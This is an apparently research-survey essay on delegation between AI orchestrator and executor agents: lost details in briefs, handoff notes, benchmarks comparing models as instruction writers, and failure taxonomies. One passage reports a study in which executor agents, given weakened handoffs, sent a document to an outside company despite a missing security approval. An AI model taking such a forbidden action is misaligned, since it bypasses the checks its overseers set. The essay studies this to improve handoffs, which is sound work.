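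When models delegate, they can leave out small details that the program needs to work. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built software agents for simulated businesses, and one of the harnesses divided each job between an orchestrator and a coding subagent that saw only the orchestrator's instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input or output fields were lost in the handoff, though the strongest models didn't lose them this way. A wrong field name can make a program fail completely. One agent built by Claude Haiku 4.5 required a field called "message" where the benchmark supplied "messages", and it failed before the evaluation began. Srivastava and colleagues don't trace this error to the handoff.

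The length of a brief is a poor guide to which of these faults it has. *Delegent* (2026) describes a harness in which a large model hands parts of a coding job to a small one. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote briefs of about 130 words, compared with 45 for GPT-6.1 Sol, but the two models were delegating different work. Claude mostly asked the small model to investigate the code before the first edit, while GPT-6.1 Sol mostly handed over rounds of editing and testing that it had already started.

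A handoff can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that a document can't go to an outside company because a security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor notes that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. In AM-Bench's terms, the handoff has turned a complete constraint into an ambiguous one.

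The researchers confirmed that the reviewer had found the problem, varied the handoff, and recorded what the executor did. No executor took the forbidden action when the handoff repeated the finding unchanged, but 60.8% did when it deferred the matter to somebody else. In one test, 81.2% of executors took the forbidden action after a weakened handoff. The rate was still 73.4% when the researchers added only the name of the missing approval, but it fell to zero when they added only a label with an instruction to stop.

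These rates don't show how often models soften requirements on their own, because the experimenters chose conditions that weakened the handoffs, such as an existing plan or repeated assurances that the risk was low. They also instructed the executor not to treat a caveat as an obstacle. The repair is better evidence that an executor that reads "approval is missing" may not conclude that it has to wait.

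### What the orchestrator doesn't hear back

The executor also has to pass information back to the orchestrator. In the *Lost in Delegation* experiments, websites refused access on 13% of page visits by single agents, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the executor reports it. Otherwise, the orchestrator may be unable to tell whether a figure came from the official source or was a guess made after three failed visits.

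On items where a site had refused access, single agents answered 73% correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. These gaps of 19 and 21 points are about twice the average difference on newer questions. They are consistent with delegation making it harder to recover from a failure, but they don't prove it. The agents chose which pages to visit, so the items with refusals differ between setups and may also differ in difficulty. When the researchers told executors to report blocked pages, GPT-5 recovered only a small part of its loss and GPT-OSS did worse.

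*SearchSwarm* (2026), which presents a harness for long research tasks, gives the same reason for requiring sources in every executor's report. Without them, the orchestrator can't distinguish a well-supported conclusion from an invented one. The paper also reports that executors whose briefs contained only a bare task instruction tended to search aimlessly or reinvestigate what the orchestrator had already confirmed.

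An orchestrator has to decide whether to believe an executor's answer even when it can't check it. Claude and Qwen sometimes questioned or rejected answers. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS seldom did, but they often sent out the same task again. GPT-5 did this for up to 54% of tasks on the older GDP figures.

When orchestrators openly challenged an answer, they were mostly justified. They challenged about 3% of all answers but only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct ones. In one rare exception, the executor correctly gave 2016 as the publication year of the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*, but the orchestrator, GPT-OSS, put it at 2022 and challenged the answer. Orchestrators were much less selective about repeating tasks. They repeated 6.4% of tasks with older items, and 8.8% with newer ones, after the executor had already returned the right answer. GPT-5's many repeats on the older GDP figures used extra calls but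 can't have lowered its accuracy much, since it got at least 97% of those figures right.

A few briefs also contained more than one item, despite the instruction to send one at a time. GPT-OSS combined items in 2.7% of its briefs under forced delegation and 4.5% under optional delegation. One of these briefs asked for the years of five books, too many for an executor with two searches to look up if it doesn't know them.

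### How far the results carry over

The questions in *Lost in Delegation* are simple and independent of each other, which makes mistakes easy to see but removes most reasons to delegate. A single agent can easily hold five book titles in its context, so the experiment shows the drawbacks of delegation in a setting where it has few benefits. Delegation might help more in a long investigation, where search results would fill a single agent's context. It might also do more harm there, because a wrong detail in an early brief could affect every later one.

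Using the same model to write and execute the briefs also matters. If GPT-5 associates a title with a song, a second copy is likely to find the song just as plausible. A different executor might object more often, or it might understand the briefs less well. Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test pairs of different models.

All four models date from 2025, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. In the *Delegent* tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved slightly more coding tasks when it delegated than when it worked alone. The difficulty may well persist in newer models, because every model has a training cutoff and has to write briefs about things that happened after it.

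### Notes for a successor

In the examples above, the orchestrator had the user's exact words and altered them. A different problem arises when it has to pass on its own observations, because it may not yet be able to tell which ones matter.

Liu (2026), *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied what models write when they delegate, using 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. An agent gets one attempt at a world, called a life, and scores from 0 to 5 marks for how far it gets. Agents that know nothing about the rules do badly, but those given a 300-character statement of the rules, about two sentences, score at least 4.6 on average with each of the six models tested. A 300-character limit is therefore large enough for everything a successor needs.

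The main comparison is between a chain and a single agent. In the chain, eight agents play one life each, and each leaves the next a note of up to 300 characters. The single agent plays all eight lives and remembers everything. Both meet the same situations in the same order. With R for the chain's average score over lives five to eight, M for the single agent's, and S for the score of an agent with no information,

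loss = M − R, and

loss as a share of what the single agent learned = (M − R) / (M − S).

| Model | No information (S) | Chain of notes (R) | Single agent (M) | Loss | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 0.44 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 0.64 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 0.67 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 0.59 | 48% |
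| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 0.26 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 0.43 | 39% |

All six models lost some of what they had learned when one agent handed over to the next. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives. For the other two, it did about as well as the single agent had done after two and a half or three. The models that learned more weren't always better at handing it over. GPT-5.6 Luna learned more than GPT-6 Luna but lost a larger share of it.

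### Why notes written from notes lose more

A chain differs from a single agent in three ways: the agent changes, the note is short, and each note after the first draws on an earlier note. Liu separated these with two further chains. In the first, each agent receives the complete record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the second, the next agent still receives only 300 characters, but the writer can read the complete record while writing them. If F is the score with the full record and C the score with notes written from the record, then

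M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The first term is the loss from changing the agent, the second is the loss from compressing the record once, and the third is the loss from compressing it repeatedly. For each of three models, Liu ran all the chains on the ten worlds where that model had lost the most.

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Share of loss regained by writing from the record |
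|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

A new agent with the full record did roughly as well as the agent whose work it recorded. Limiting the notes to a short length reduced performance somewhat, but for the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could read the full record, these models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss with notes no longer than before.

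The 70% and 82% are probably a little too high. Liu picked the worlds with the largest measured losses, and a chain's bad luck in a world made that world more likely to be picked. Results on wider sets of worlds avoid most of this problem. GPT-6.1 Sol regained 0.39 of 0.64 marks (61%) on all 56 worlds, and GPT-6 Astra regained 0.45 of 0.54 marks (83%) on 29 worlds.

An invented example shows why the record helps. Suppose a machine starts only if the player pulls a lever while a lamp is green. The first agent pulls the lever while the lamp is red, nothing happens, and it writes that the lever does nothing. The second agent tries the lever anyway, while the lamp is green, and writes that the lever works. Neither agent mentions the lamp, because neither had reason to think it mattered. A third agent that reads only the latest note can't work out the rule. If it could read the records of both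 attempts, it could compare the two scenes and notice the lamp.

Liu's results by world fit this account. GPT-6.1 Sol's chain lost only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, 0.62 in the 20 it solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 in the other 23. When one agent can work out the whole rule, it can write it down. In the notes from GPT-6.1 Sol's ten worst worlds, 65% of claims describe events from a single game and 16% state general rules.

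The notes also stop improving. The share of the rules that GPT-6.1 Sol's notes state correctly rises from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth and then stays there. A fact that one note states correctly has an 89% chance of being correct in the next, and a missing fact has a 14% chance of appearing. If p is the share of facts in the note, gains and losses balance when

0.89p + 0.14(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.14 / 0.25 = 56%.

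This estimate ignores differences between worlds and facts that the notes state wrongly, but it comes close to the observed 50%. Liu describes the chain as good at keeping conclusions but poor at reaching them, which seems right for a single handoff. But if handoffs are independent, a fact with an 89% chance of surviving each one has only a 44% chance of surviving all seven (0.89⁷). Forgetting therefore also contributes to the plateau.

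Ordinary notes worked better when they could be longer. GPT-6.1 Sol's chain scored 1.65 on its ten worst worlds with a 300-character limit and 3.83 with a 1,500-character limit, presumably because a longer note has room for observations that the writer can't yet explain. Doubling the longer limit brought no further gain. Changing the instructions had much less effect. Asking the writer to revise the old note instead of starting afresh raised the score only from 1.65 to 1.98, and asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it to 1.57.

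An orchestrator that writes a brief with the whole investigation still in its context compresses the investigation once. Compression happens more than once if the harness has already replaced the early part of the conversation with a summary, or if an executor works from the brief it received to write briefs for its own executors. In those cases, Liu's results support keeping the full record in a file and letting whoever writes the next brief read it. The UT Austin slides similarly advise passing the original files along.

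The worlds are synthetic, and Liu doesn't claim that the losses would be as large in real work. A 300-character note is also much shorter than most briefs. But the rules in real research seldom fit into two sentences, and an orchestrator may be unable to tell which half of them its notes have missed.

### Handoffs in real coding work

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured handoffs between coding agents working on real software bugs. They interrupted one agent at set points, such as its first edit or first test result, and had a second agent take over the same files. Along with the files, the second agent received either nothing, the first agent's complete log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields for things like changed files and test results. Combining 181 interruptions, four kinds of handoff and three successor models gave 2,172 runs.

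Successors with any record of the earlier work took fewer steps than those with only the files, 57% to 59% fewer with the log and 20% to 46% fewer with either kind of note. The records had a smaller effect on whether successors fixed the bug. The log raised the success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. The notes raised it by 9 to 11 points for the weakest successor, Devstral, but by at most 5 points for the other two, a gain that could have been chance.

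These successors could read the code and run the tests, so with extra work they could rediscover most of what a note left out. That probably explains why poor handoffs added steps more than they reduced successes. Handoff notes saved the most work after an agent had seen a test fail and tried a first repair, because the files alone don't show what failed or why the code changed. An executor can't run a test to find out which definition the user settled on last week.

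The full log made the successor's first prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note. With Gemma and Devstral, the log still required no more text in total than the notes, because the successor spent fewer steps looking around. Qwen used more tokens with the log, at 811,000 per run compared with about 600,000 to 660,000 with the notes.

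## Comparisons of models as authors of instructions

The delegation experiments show what can go wrong in a model's briefs, but they are a poor basis for ranking models as authors. Stojanovska and colleagues had each model delegate to copies of itself, so a wrong answer could come from a bad brief or from a copy misreading a good one. To compare authors, researchers have changed the orchestrator while keeping the same executors, had a judge grade the delegation, or examined the written instructions and how other agents interpreted them. Models differ a lot by all of these measures, but it is much less clear how much of the difference comes from how they write.

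### Replacing the orchestrator

In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or give the final answer, so it can't search or open files itself. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, selects context from the work so far, and chooses the executor's tools and model. The executor sees only the instruction and the selected context.

The researchers tested this system on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Answering a GAIA question may require several searches or work on files.

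| Orchestrator | Executor | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.97 |
| None (single agent) | Gemini 3 Flash | 49.09 |

With the same executor, replacing Gemini 3 Flash as orchestrator with the small model Qwen3-8B reduced the number of correct answers from 132 to 94, a drop of 23 percentage points (rough 95% interval: 13 to 33). The choice of questions is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The system with Qwen3-8B as orchestrator still scored 8 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash working alone, although that gap could be due to chance.

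The executor mattered nearly as much as the orchestrator. Accuracy fell by 19 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 3 Flash as executor while Gemini 3 Flash remained the orchestrator. Qwen3-8B is probably a much weaker model than Claude Haiku 4.5, so if anything the comparison understates how much the executor matters.

In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) varied the size of the model in each role and reached a different conclusion. Their 3,869 questions require a chain of facts, such as a person's father and then the father's mother. The orchestrator sends out short sub-questions that must each make sense on their own, and the executors look up the answers in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A third model, Qwen3-32B, always writes the final answer, using only the original question, the sub-questions and the executors' reports.

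The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four runs. In the second column, the executor is always Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model. In the third, the orchestrator is always DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest.

| Model | As orchestrator | As executor | In both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9 | 39.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 40.0 | 27.3 |
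| Qwen3-8B | 29.6 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3 | 40.7 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.9 | 40.5 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.8 |

Cai and colleagues found that a better orchestrator raised the score by 11.3 points, while a better executor raised it by only 2.6. They therefore recommend using a strong orchestrator with small executors.

However, the 2.6-point figure applies only under the best orchestrator, and the last column gives results for weaker ones. Under a Qwen3-14B orchestrator, replacing the 1.7B executor with a 14B one raised the score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.5 under DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Qwen3-32B, the gains were 2.9 and 1.3. The two smaller orchestrators do not show this pattern. Perhaps a stronger executor can make up for a mediocre brief but adds less when the brief is good.

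The executors' work was also easy. Each had at most three turns, and in a separate set of 6,348 lookups, the 1.7B model searched more than once in only 11. In AOrchestra, executors could take up to 50 steps and had to process files as well as search. Most research tasks are probably more like AOrchestra's, so the advice to use small executors may not apply to them.

Nearly half of the orchestrator's 11.3 points came from the last step, from Qwen3-32B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Cai and colleagues avoided using DeepSeek to write the final answers because its training data may have included the benchmark questions. The same worry applies to its use as an orchestrator, because a model trained on a question can write sub-questions that point toward the answer, and the answer writer receives those sub-questions. The researchers did exclude 256 questions that the orchestrator answered without delegating.

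### What the replacement mixes together

An example from Cai and colleagues shows why a better orchestrator isn't necessarily a better writer of instructions. The task is to identify the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. DeepSeek-V4-Flash first instructs an executor to identify Hugh's father, and then the father's mother. Qwen3-1.7B instead tells the executor to identify Hugh's mother. The executor correctly reports that she was Anne Livingstone, but Qwen3-1.7B then requests information about her parents, and the final answer is wrong.

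The mistake was in the plan, not in the brief. "Who was Hugh Montgomerie's mother?" is short, self-contained and unambiguous, and the smallest model in the study carried it out correctly.

An orchestrator's score therefore depends on at least three abilities: choosing the right subtasks, writing briefs for them, and merging the reports into an answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a task succeeds only if all three go well, and that a strong orchestrator manages them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91. Its success rate is

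0.95 × 0.93 × 0.91 ≈ 0.80.

A replacement that plans badly but writes just as well might score

0.67 × 0.93 × 0.91 ≈ 0.57,

and one that plans well but writes bad briefs might score

0.95 × 0.66 × 0.91 ≈ 0.57.

The two scores in AOrchestra can't be used on their own to distinguish the two kinds of weak orchestrator. Scores also depend on how persistent the orchestrator is. When Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to orchestrate, it also made 56% more attempts, so its improvement may not have come from better briefs. Cai and colleagues use a fixed answer writer, which removes merging from the comparison, but their orchestrator still decides what to ask and when to stop.

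Ruan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the brief in a test on 50 GAIA questions. They varied only the context the executor received, keeping its model, tools and standing instructions the same. They report average accuracy of 96% with context selected by the orchestrator, 86% with only the instruction, and 84% with the orchestrator's whole context. The results by difficulty level don't quite fit these averages. They imply that the test had 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard questions, and that the executor answered 46, 42 and 42 correctly under the three conditions, or 92%, 84% and 84%. A difference of four questions out of 50 could easily be chance, although it is in the expected direction.

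### Grading the delegation

A judge can grade the steps of an orchestrator's work separately. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds, including writing long reports, searching the web and diagnosing software failures. All ten could choose executors from the same pool of six models. An orchestrator couldn't use the tools or answer by itself, and the framework hid part of the task from it, so it had to delegate.

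Average task scores ranged from 25.2 for Qwen3-30B to 50.5 for GPT-5.4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 second at 43.5. Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1 were effectively tied, with scores between 40.3 and 40.6. In five repeated runs of selected models and tasks, scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.6 points.

A language model then read the record of each run and gave the orchestrator 0 to 100 points each for decomposition (splitting up the task), delegation and aggregation (merging the results). GPT-5.4 was again the strongest and most consistent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Claude was about equally good at all three, while Qwen was better at decomposition and delegation than at aggregation. Aggregation had the lowest scores overall, and the weaker models had particular trouble with it. If these scores are accurate, much of the difference between orchestrators may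 arise during aggregation, after the executors have finished.

The delegation score is still not a score for brief writing. The judge's instructions ask whether each executor has a specific role that doesn't overlap with others, whether the chosen model suits the job, whether the number of executors is justified, and whether the task is "concrete, bounded, and actionable". Only the last of these is mainly about the text of the brief. None asks whether the brief supplies facts that the executor lacks, or whether the orchestrator invented any. GPT-5's request for the release year of the song "The Night We Met", when the user meant a novel, is concrete, bounded and actionable. (Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, also grade delegation, but mainly by when a model delegates and to which kind of executor.)

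To check the judge, Gao and colleagues had a person score 50 runs of each kind of task. For delegation, the person's scores and the judge's had a correlation of 0.77 and a rank correlation of 0.68. That is reasonable agreement, but the judge's scores account for only about 59% of the variation in the person's (0.77² ≈ 0.59). Some of the agreement probably comes from runs that anyone would call good or bad, so the correlation doesn't show that the judge can rank two competent orchestrators. Because only one person scored the runs, we also can't tell how closely two people would agree.

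A more direct test of a judge is whether its grades predict what executors do. *VeriLadder* (2026) provides this test for written descriptions of digital circuits. One language model grades each description on four qualities, and another tries to rebuild the circuit from the description alone.

| Quality with a low grade | Circuits rebuilt (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.4 |
| Completeness only | 54.9 |
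| Unambiguity only | 51.7 |
| Consistency only | 19.0 |

A judge's grades can therefore help predict whether a reader will succeed. They also don't depend much on which model gives them. When a model from another family graded 297 of the designs, its rankings correlated with the first judge's at 0.80 to 0.87, depending on the quality being graded. The percentages don't isolate the effect of bad writing, because complicated circuits may be harder both to describe and to build. But the figure for inconsistent descriptions is strikingly low, and the SwarmBench judge isn't told to look for contradictions in a brief.

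Researchers can identify some defects without a judge. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, could count the handoffs that lost the exact name of an input or output field. Such counts are narrow, but they measure the written brief itself and allow a fair comparison when every author has the same information to pass on.

### Examining the specification and what others build from it

A specification's length is easy to measure but is a bad guide to its quality. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026) asked several coding products to each write a specification for the same utility and then build the utility from it. The utility converts database scripts from Oracle's SQL dialect to PostgreSQL's. Amazon's Kiro's specification was about 1,597 lines long, and Google's Gemini's was about 193.

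The researchers then had some of the products build the utility from another product's specification, and ran the resulting utilities on 1,802 scripts with reference translations. The table shows the share of translated scripts that were valid SQL, and how similar their structure was to the reference translations, from 0 to 1.

| Builder | Valid SQL, Kiro's specification (%) | Valid SQL, Gemini's specification (%) | Similarity, Kiro's specification | Similarity, Gemini's specification |
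|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 33.7 | 43.5 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 45.5 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.4 | 63.0 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

All three builders, including Kiro, produced more valid SQL from Gemini's specification than from Kiro's, which was eight times as long. Two of the three also scored higher on similarity with Gemini's specification.

The worst result came from Gemini building from Kiro's specification. The researchers repeated the run because the result looked odd, and again almost none of the output was valid (2.3%). But the two runs failed in different ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in words and symbols with the reference was 0.68 in the first run, close to Gemini's score with its own specification, and 0.035 in the second.

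When Gemini first rewrote Kiro's specification in its preferred form, its valid SQL rose to 43.6%. The rewrite started from the same information, so the form of the original seems to have been part of the problem. But rewriting the specification lowered Copilot's valid SQL from 43.4% to 14.1%, so a specification that suits one model evidently may not suit another.

This is better evidence about authors than an orchestrator swap, because different readers get the same text, but it is limited. Each author contributed one specification, Copilot's went only to Copilot, and most combinations of author and reader produced one utility. Running a utility on 1,802 scripts measures it precisely, but the utility is still the result of a single attempt. In an earlier round with human review and tuning, Kiro's own specification led to 57.8% valid SQL instead of 33.7%, a larger difference than most of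 those between authors.

Kiro building from Gemini's specification and Copilot building from its own have identical rates of valid SQL (43.51%) and exact matches (13.15%), which looks odd. The two utilities may have treated most scripts alike, or somebody may have copied a figure into the wrong row. The tools that wrote the specifications are also products that combine a model with a harness, so the results don't show that Gemini the model writes better specifications than whichever model Kiro was using.

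Research ideas can be inspected in a similar way. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) introduces SGI-Bench, in which a model reads about a research problem and its existing solutions, then proposes a new approach. The proposal must state the core idea, the steps and their order, the data, the measures of success and the expected outcome. GPT-5's proposals scored 85.72 for detail, the highest of 24 models, and 18.87 for feasibility.

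This doesn't mean that 19% of the proposals were feasible. Nobody tried them. Each score is the average of a computed measure and the share of comparisons in which judges preferred the model's idea to one written by an expert:

detail = (completeness + win rate) / 2,

feasibility = (similarity to an expert's workflow + win rate) / 2.

Completeness measures whether the required parts are present, with a penalty for repetition. It can't exceed 100, so GPT-5 won at least 2 × 85.72 − 100 ≈ 71% of the comparisons on detail. Similarity can't be below 0, so GPT-5 won at most 2 × 18.87 ≈ 38% of the comparisons on feasibility. The judges, which were also language models, therefore usually found GPT-5's ideas more detailed but less feasible than the experts'.

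The other half of the feasibility score is harder to defend because it rewards proposals that follow the expert's workflow, so a different approach that would work loses points. That may be why all 24 models scored so low for feasibility, between 14.1 and 22.9. Their scores for detail ranged from 43.1 to 85.7. The three models with the most detail, all from the GPT-5 family, were slightly below the median for feasibility, though the differences in feasibility are too small to mean much.

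The paper's list of common omissions is more useful than its scores. Proposals refer to data without explaining how to get or prepare it. They describe a training procedure but leave out its settings and the computing power it needs, or name a component without specifying the solver, the training objective or how to evaluate it. They also don't explain how the output of one step feeds into the next. Many of these omissions would fail Ma and colleagues' test, because a competent implementer would have to guess at the method. However, the models were writing proposals, and might have included more if the prompt had asked for instructions to an executor. All 24 models are also from 2025 or earlier.

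### Freezing the briefs

To compare models purely as authors, an experimenter would have to give them all the same task to write instructions for and prevent them from doing anything else.

1. Take a set of research tasks with programs that can check the results, and fix how each one splits into subtasks.
2. Give every author model the same subtask and the same record of earlier work. The record should contain facts that the executor will need, along with plenty that it won't.
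3. Have each author write several briefs for each subtask, and save them unchanged.
4. Give every saved brief to several different executors, each with a fresh context, the same tools and the same limits, and run each one more than once.
5. Score the executor's result directly, with no orchestrator to merge reports or send a correction.

This comparison isolates the effect of the text of the instructions. A model can't gain by planning better, because the subtask is fixed, or by catching an executor's mistakes, because nobody merges the results.

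Experiments should test each author with several executors because models may understand their own style best. Suppose that model A, as executor, succeeds on 70% of tasks with its own briefs and 60% with model B's, while model B succeeds on 60% with its own briefs and 50% with model A's. An experiment with only one of these executors would rank that model first as an author, although both authors average 60% across the two executors. Stojanovska and colleagues similarly note that training a model not to add unsupported details would have to work across different pairs of orchestrator and executor.

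Executors also don't always follow instructions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents in a common type of harness followed the structure of their own declared plan in only 22% to 45% of runs. If an executor ignores most of its brief, good and bad briefs will produce similar results.

The experiment would also need one comparison group of executors that receive only the user's original request and another that receive a brief written by an expert. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026) shows why the first group matters. In that study, the same three models performed 75 database conversion tasks with and without a long specification. They agreed on 83.8% of decisions with it and 83.1% without it, so the high agreement doesn't show that the specification was clear. The specification did raise the share of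 output that loaded without errors from 72.0% to 97.3%, but 19 of 42 checks on the resulting data gave correct results with or without the specification.

The same study found that the effect of identical wording can depend on where it appears. The models followed one rule 23% of the time when it came in a closing paragraph and 42% when it was in the main decision table. Two models could therefore write instructions that contain the same information but differ in quality, and a checklist of missing facts would not detect the difference.

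These comparisons need repeated runs. When the researchers repeated identical runs on 25 of the tasks, the measured benefit of the specification had a median spread of 14.4 points. They withdrew several earlier findings that were smaller than this. Many differences between author models in the portability study are also smaller than 14 points.

No published study seems to have done all of this. The portability study comes closest, since it varies both authors and readers, but it has only one specification per author and doesn't test every author with every reader. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a model writes a plan for a web task once, and an executor with its randomness turned off receives it unchanged. The brief is therefore frozen, but the study compares plan formats instead of authors. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) compares two executors, Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 5, with the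 same inputs and budgets. Its executors must follow a list of planned actions in order, which leaves them much less to interpret than a research brief would.

Fixing the subtasks has a drawback, because real orchestrators write many of their briefs in response to earlier reports. An experimenter could keep some of that by pausing real investigations halfway and asking each author for the next brief, much as Zhang and colleagues paused coding agents in MIRAGE-Bench. The cost would be manageable. Five authors, four executors, 50 subtasks, three briefs per subtask and three runs per brief come to

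5 × 4 × 50 × 3 × 3 = 9,000 runs,

fewer than half as many as in AM-Bench.

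## Logs, case reports and interviews from working research systems

Developers of research systems have described failures in ordinary use, where nobody had deliberately weakened the brief. Their records rarely include a second run with a better brief, so readers usually have to infer why a run failed.

### Anthropic's early briefs

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system. According to ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude*, early versions let the orchestrator write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that one subagent then looked into the 2021 shortage, while two others ran nearly identical searches on 2025 supply chains.

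The brief doesn't specify which shortage to research or which part of the subject each subagent should cover. Adding a year would clarify which shortage is meant, but three subagents with the same clear brief would still do the same work three times, because none of them can see what the others are doing. An orchestrator that checked its briefs one at a time could easily miss this, since each might look fine on its own.

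Willison also quotes the same account as saying that early agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with updates. A stopping point in the brief might have prevented the endless searches, although a competent person would have given up without one. Human testers also noticed that the agents preferred pages written to rank well in search engines to academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. The developers had presumably thought such guidance too obvious to write down.

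Anthropic reports that after an agent repeatedly tested a flawed tool and rewrote the tool's description, later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. For vague briefs, it gives only anecdotes, which can't show how common the briefs were or how much harm they did. The finished system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but that result reflects the use of multiple agents as well as any improvement in the briefs.

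### What the 42% figure counts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. The April 2025 version classes 41.77% of the failures as "specification issues", a much-quoted figure that does not necessarily mean that four in ten failures come from vague briefs. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents keep track of what other agents know, cites the paper as showing that most failures come from defects in specification and coordination, not from weak models.

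The contents of the category don't support that.

| Type of failure under "specification issues" | Share of all failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 17.14 |
| Not following the task's requirements | 10.98 |
| Not recognizing that the task is finished | 9.82 |
| Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 3.33 |
| Not keeping to an assigned role | 0.50 |

None of the five failure types is a vague or incomplete brief. Disobeyed instructions and lost history account for 14.81 of the 41.77 points, a little over a third. Cemri and colleagues attribute the largest type, repeated steps, to rigid rules about which agent acts when, and those rules are part of the harness.

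Some of the remaining failures may well start with the brief. Cemri and colleagues list four possible reasons for not following a task's requirements: a poor division into roles and phases, a poor prompt from the user, a model that misunderstands the prompt, and a model that understands it but doesn't comply. They don't divide the 10.98% among these reasons. An agent that doesn't notice it has finished may also have had no stopping point to look for. If the brief were to blame for every failure of these kinds, its share would be

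10.98 + 0.50 + 9.82 = 21.30%,

and the true share within the category is probably well below that.

The failure type that most resembles those in AM-Bench is under a different heading, "inter-agent misalignment". It covers agents that acted on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification, and it makes up 11.65% of failures. Including it raises the upper estimate to about 33%. The headline figure therefore includes many failures unrelated to vague briefs and omits the type that most often results from vague briefs.

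The percentages also vary. A diagram of the research method in the April version puts the category at 37.17% and the failure to ask for clarification at 2.09% instead of 11.65%. The latest version, from October 2025, puts the category at 44.2% and renames it "System Design Issues", which describes its contents better. *ToMAS* reports 1,642 runs behind the taxonomy, up from just over 200 in April.

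People can apply the labels consistently once the definitions are clear. Three annotators agreed poorly on their first five runs, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After refining the definitions, they scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two fresh sets of five. This agreement shows that people can recognize a disobeyed instruction, but not why the agent disobeyed it. The systems used GPT-4o and Claude 3, mostly for programming and mathematics problems, so even an accurate share wouldn't carry over to research agents in late 2026.

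### A larger study without a category for the brief

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (October 2026) reported on 3,211 failed debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In most of these debates, several agents answered the same question, read one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The researchers sorted the errors into six broad categories, none of which was for specification errors. The most common were failures to correct a mistake, which occurred in 94.9% of failed debates, and faulty agreement, which occurred in 83.4%.

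These figures don't contradict Cemri and colleagues', because the two studies count different things. Cemri and colleagues' shares add up to 100%, while a debate in the later study can have several labels. A brief also had little chance to go wrong in the debates, because the questions came from existing benchmarks in medicine, finance, coding and other fields, and every agent started from the same question, with no orchestrator to paraphrase it. The 94.9% figure is high partly by definition, since a debate that ends on a wrong answer has failed to correct it.

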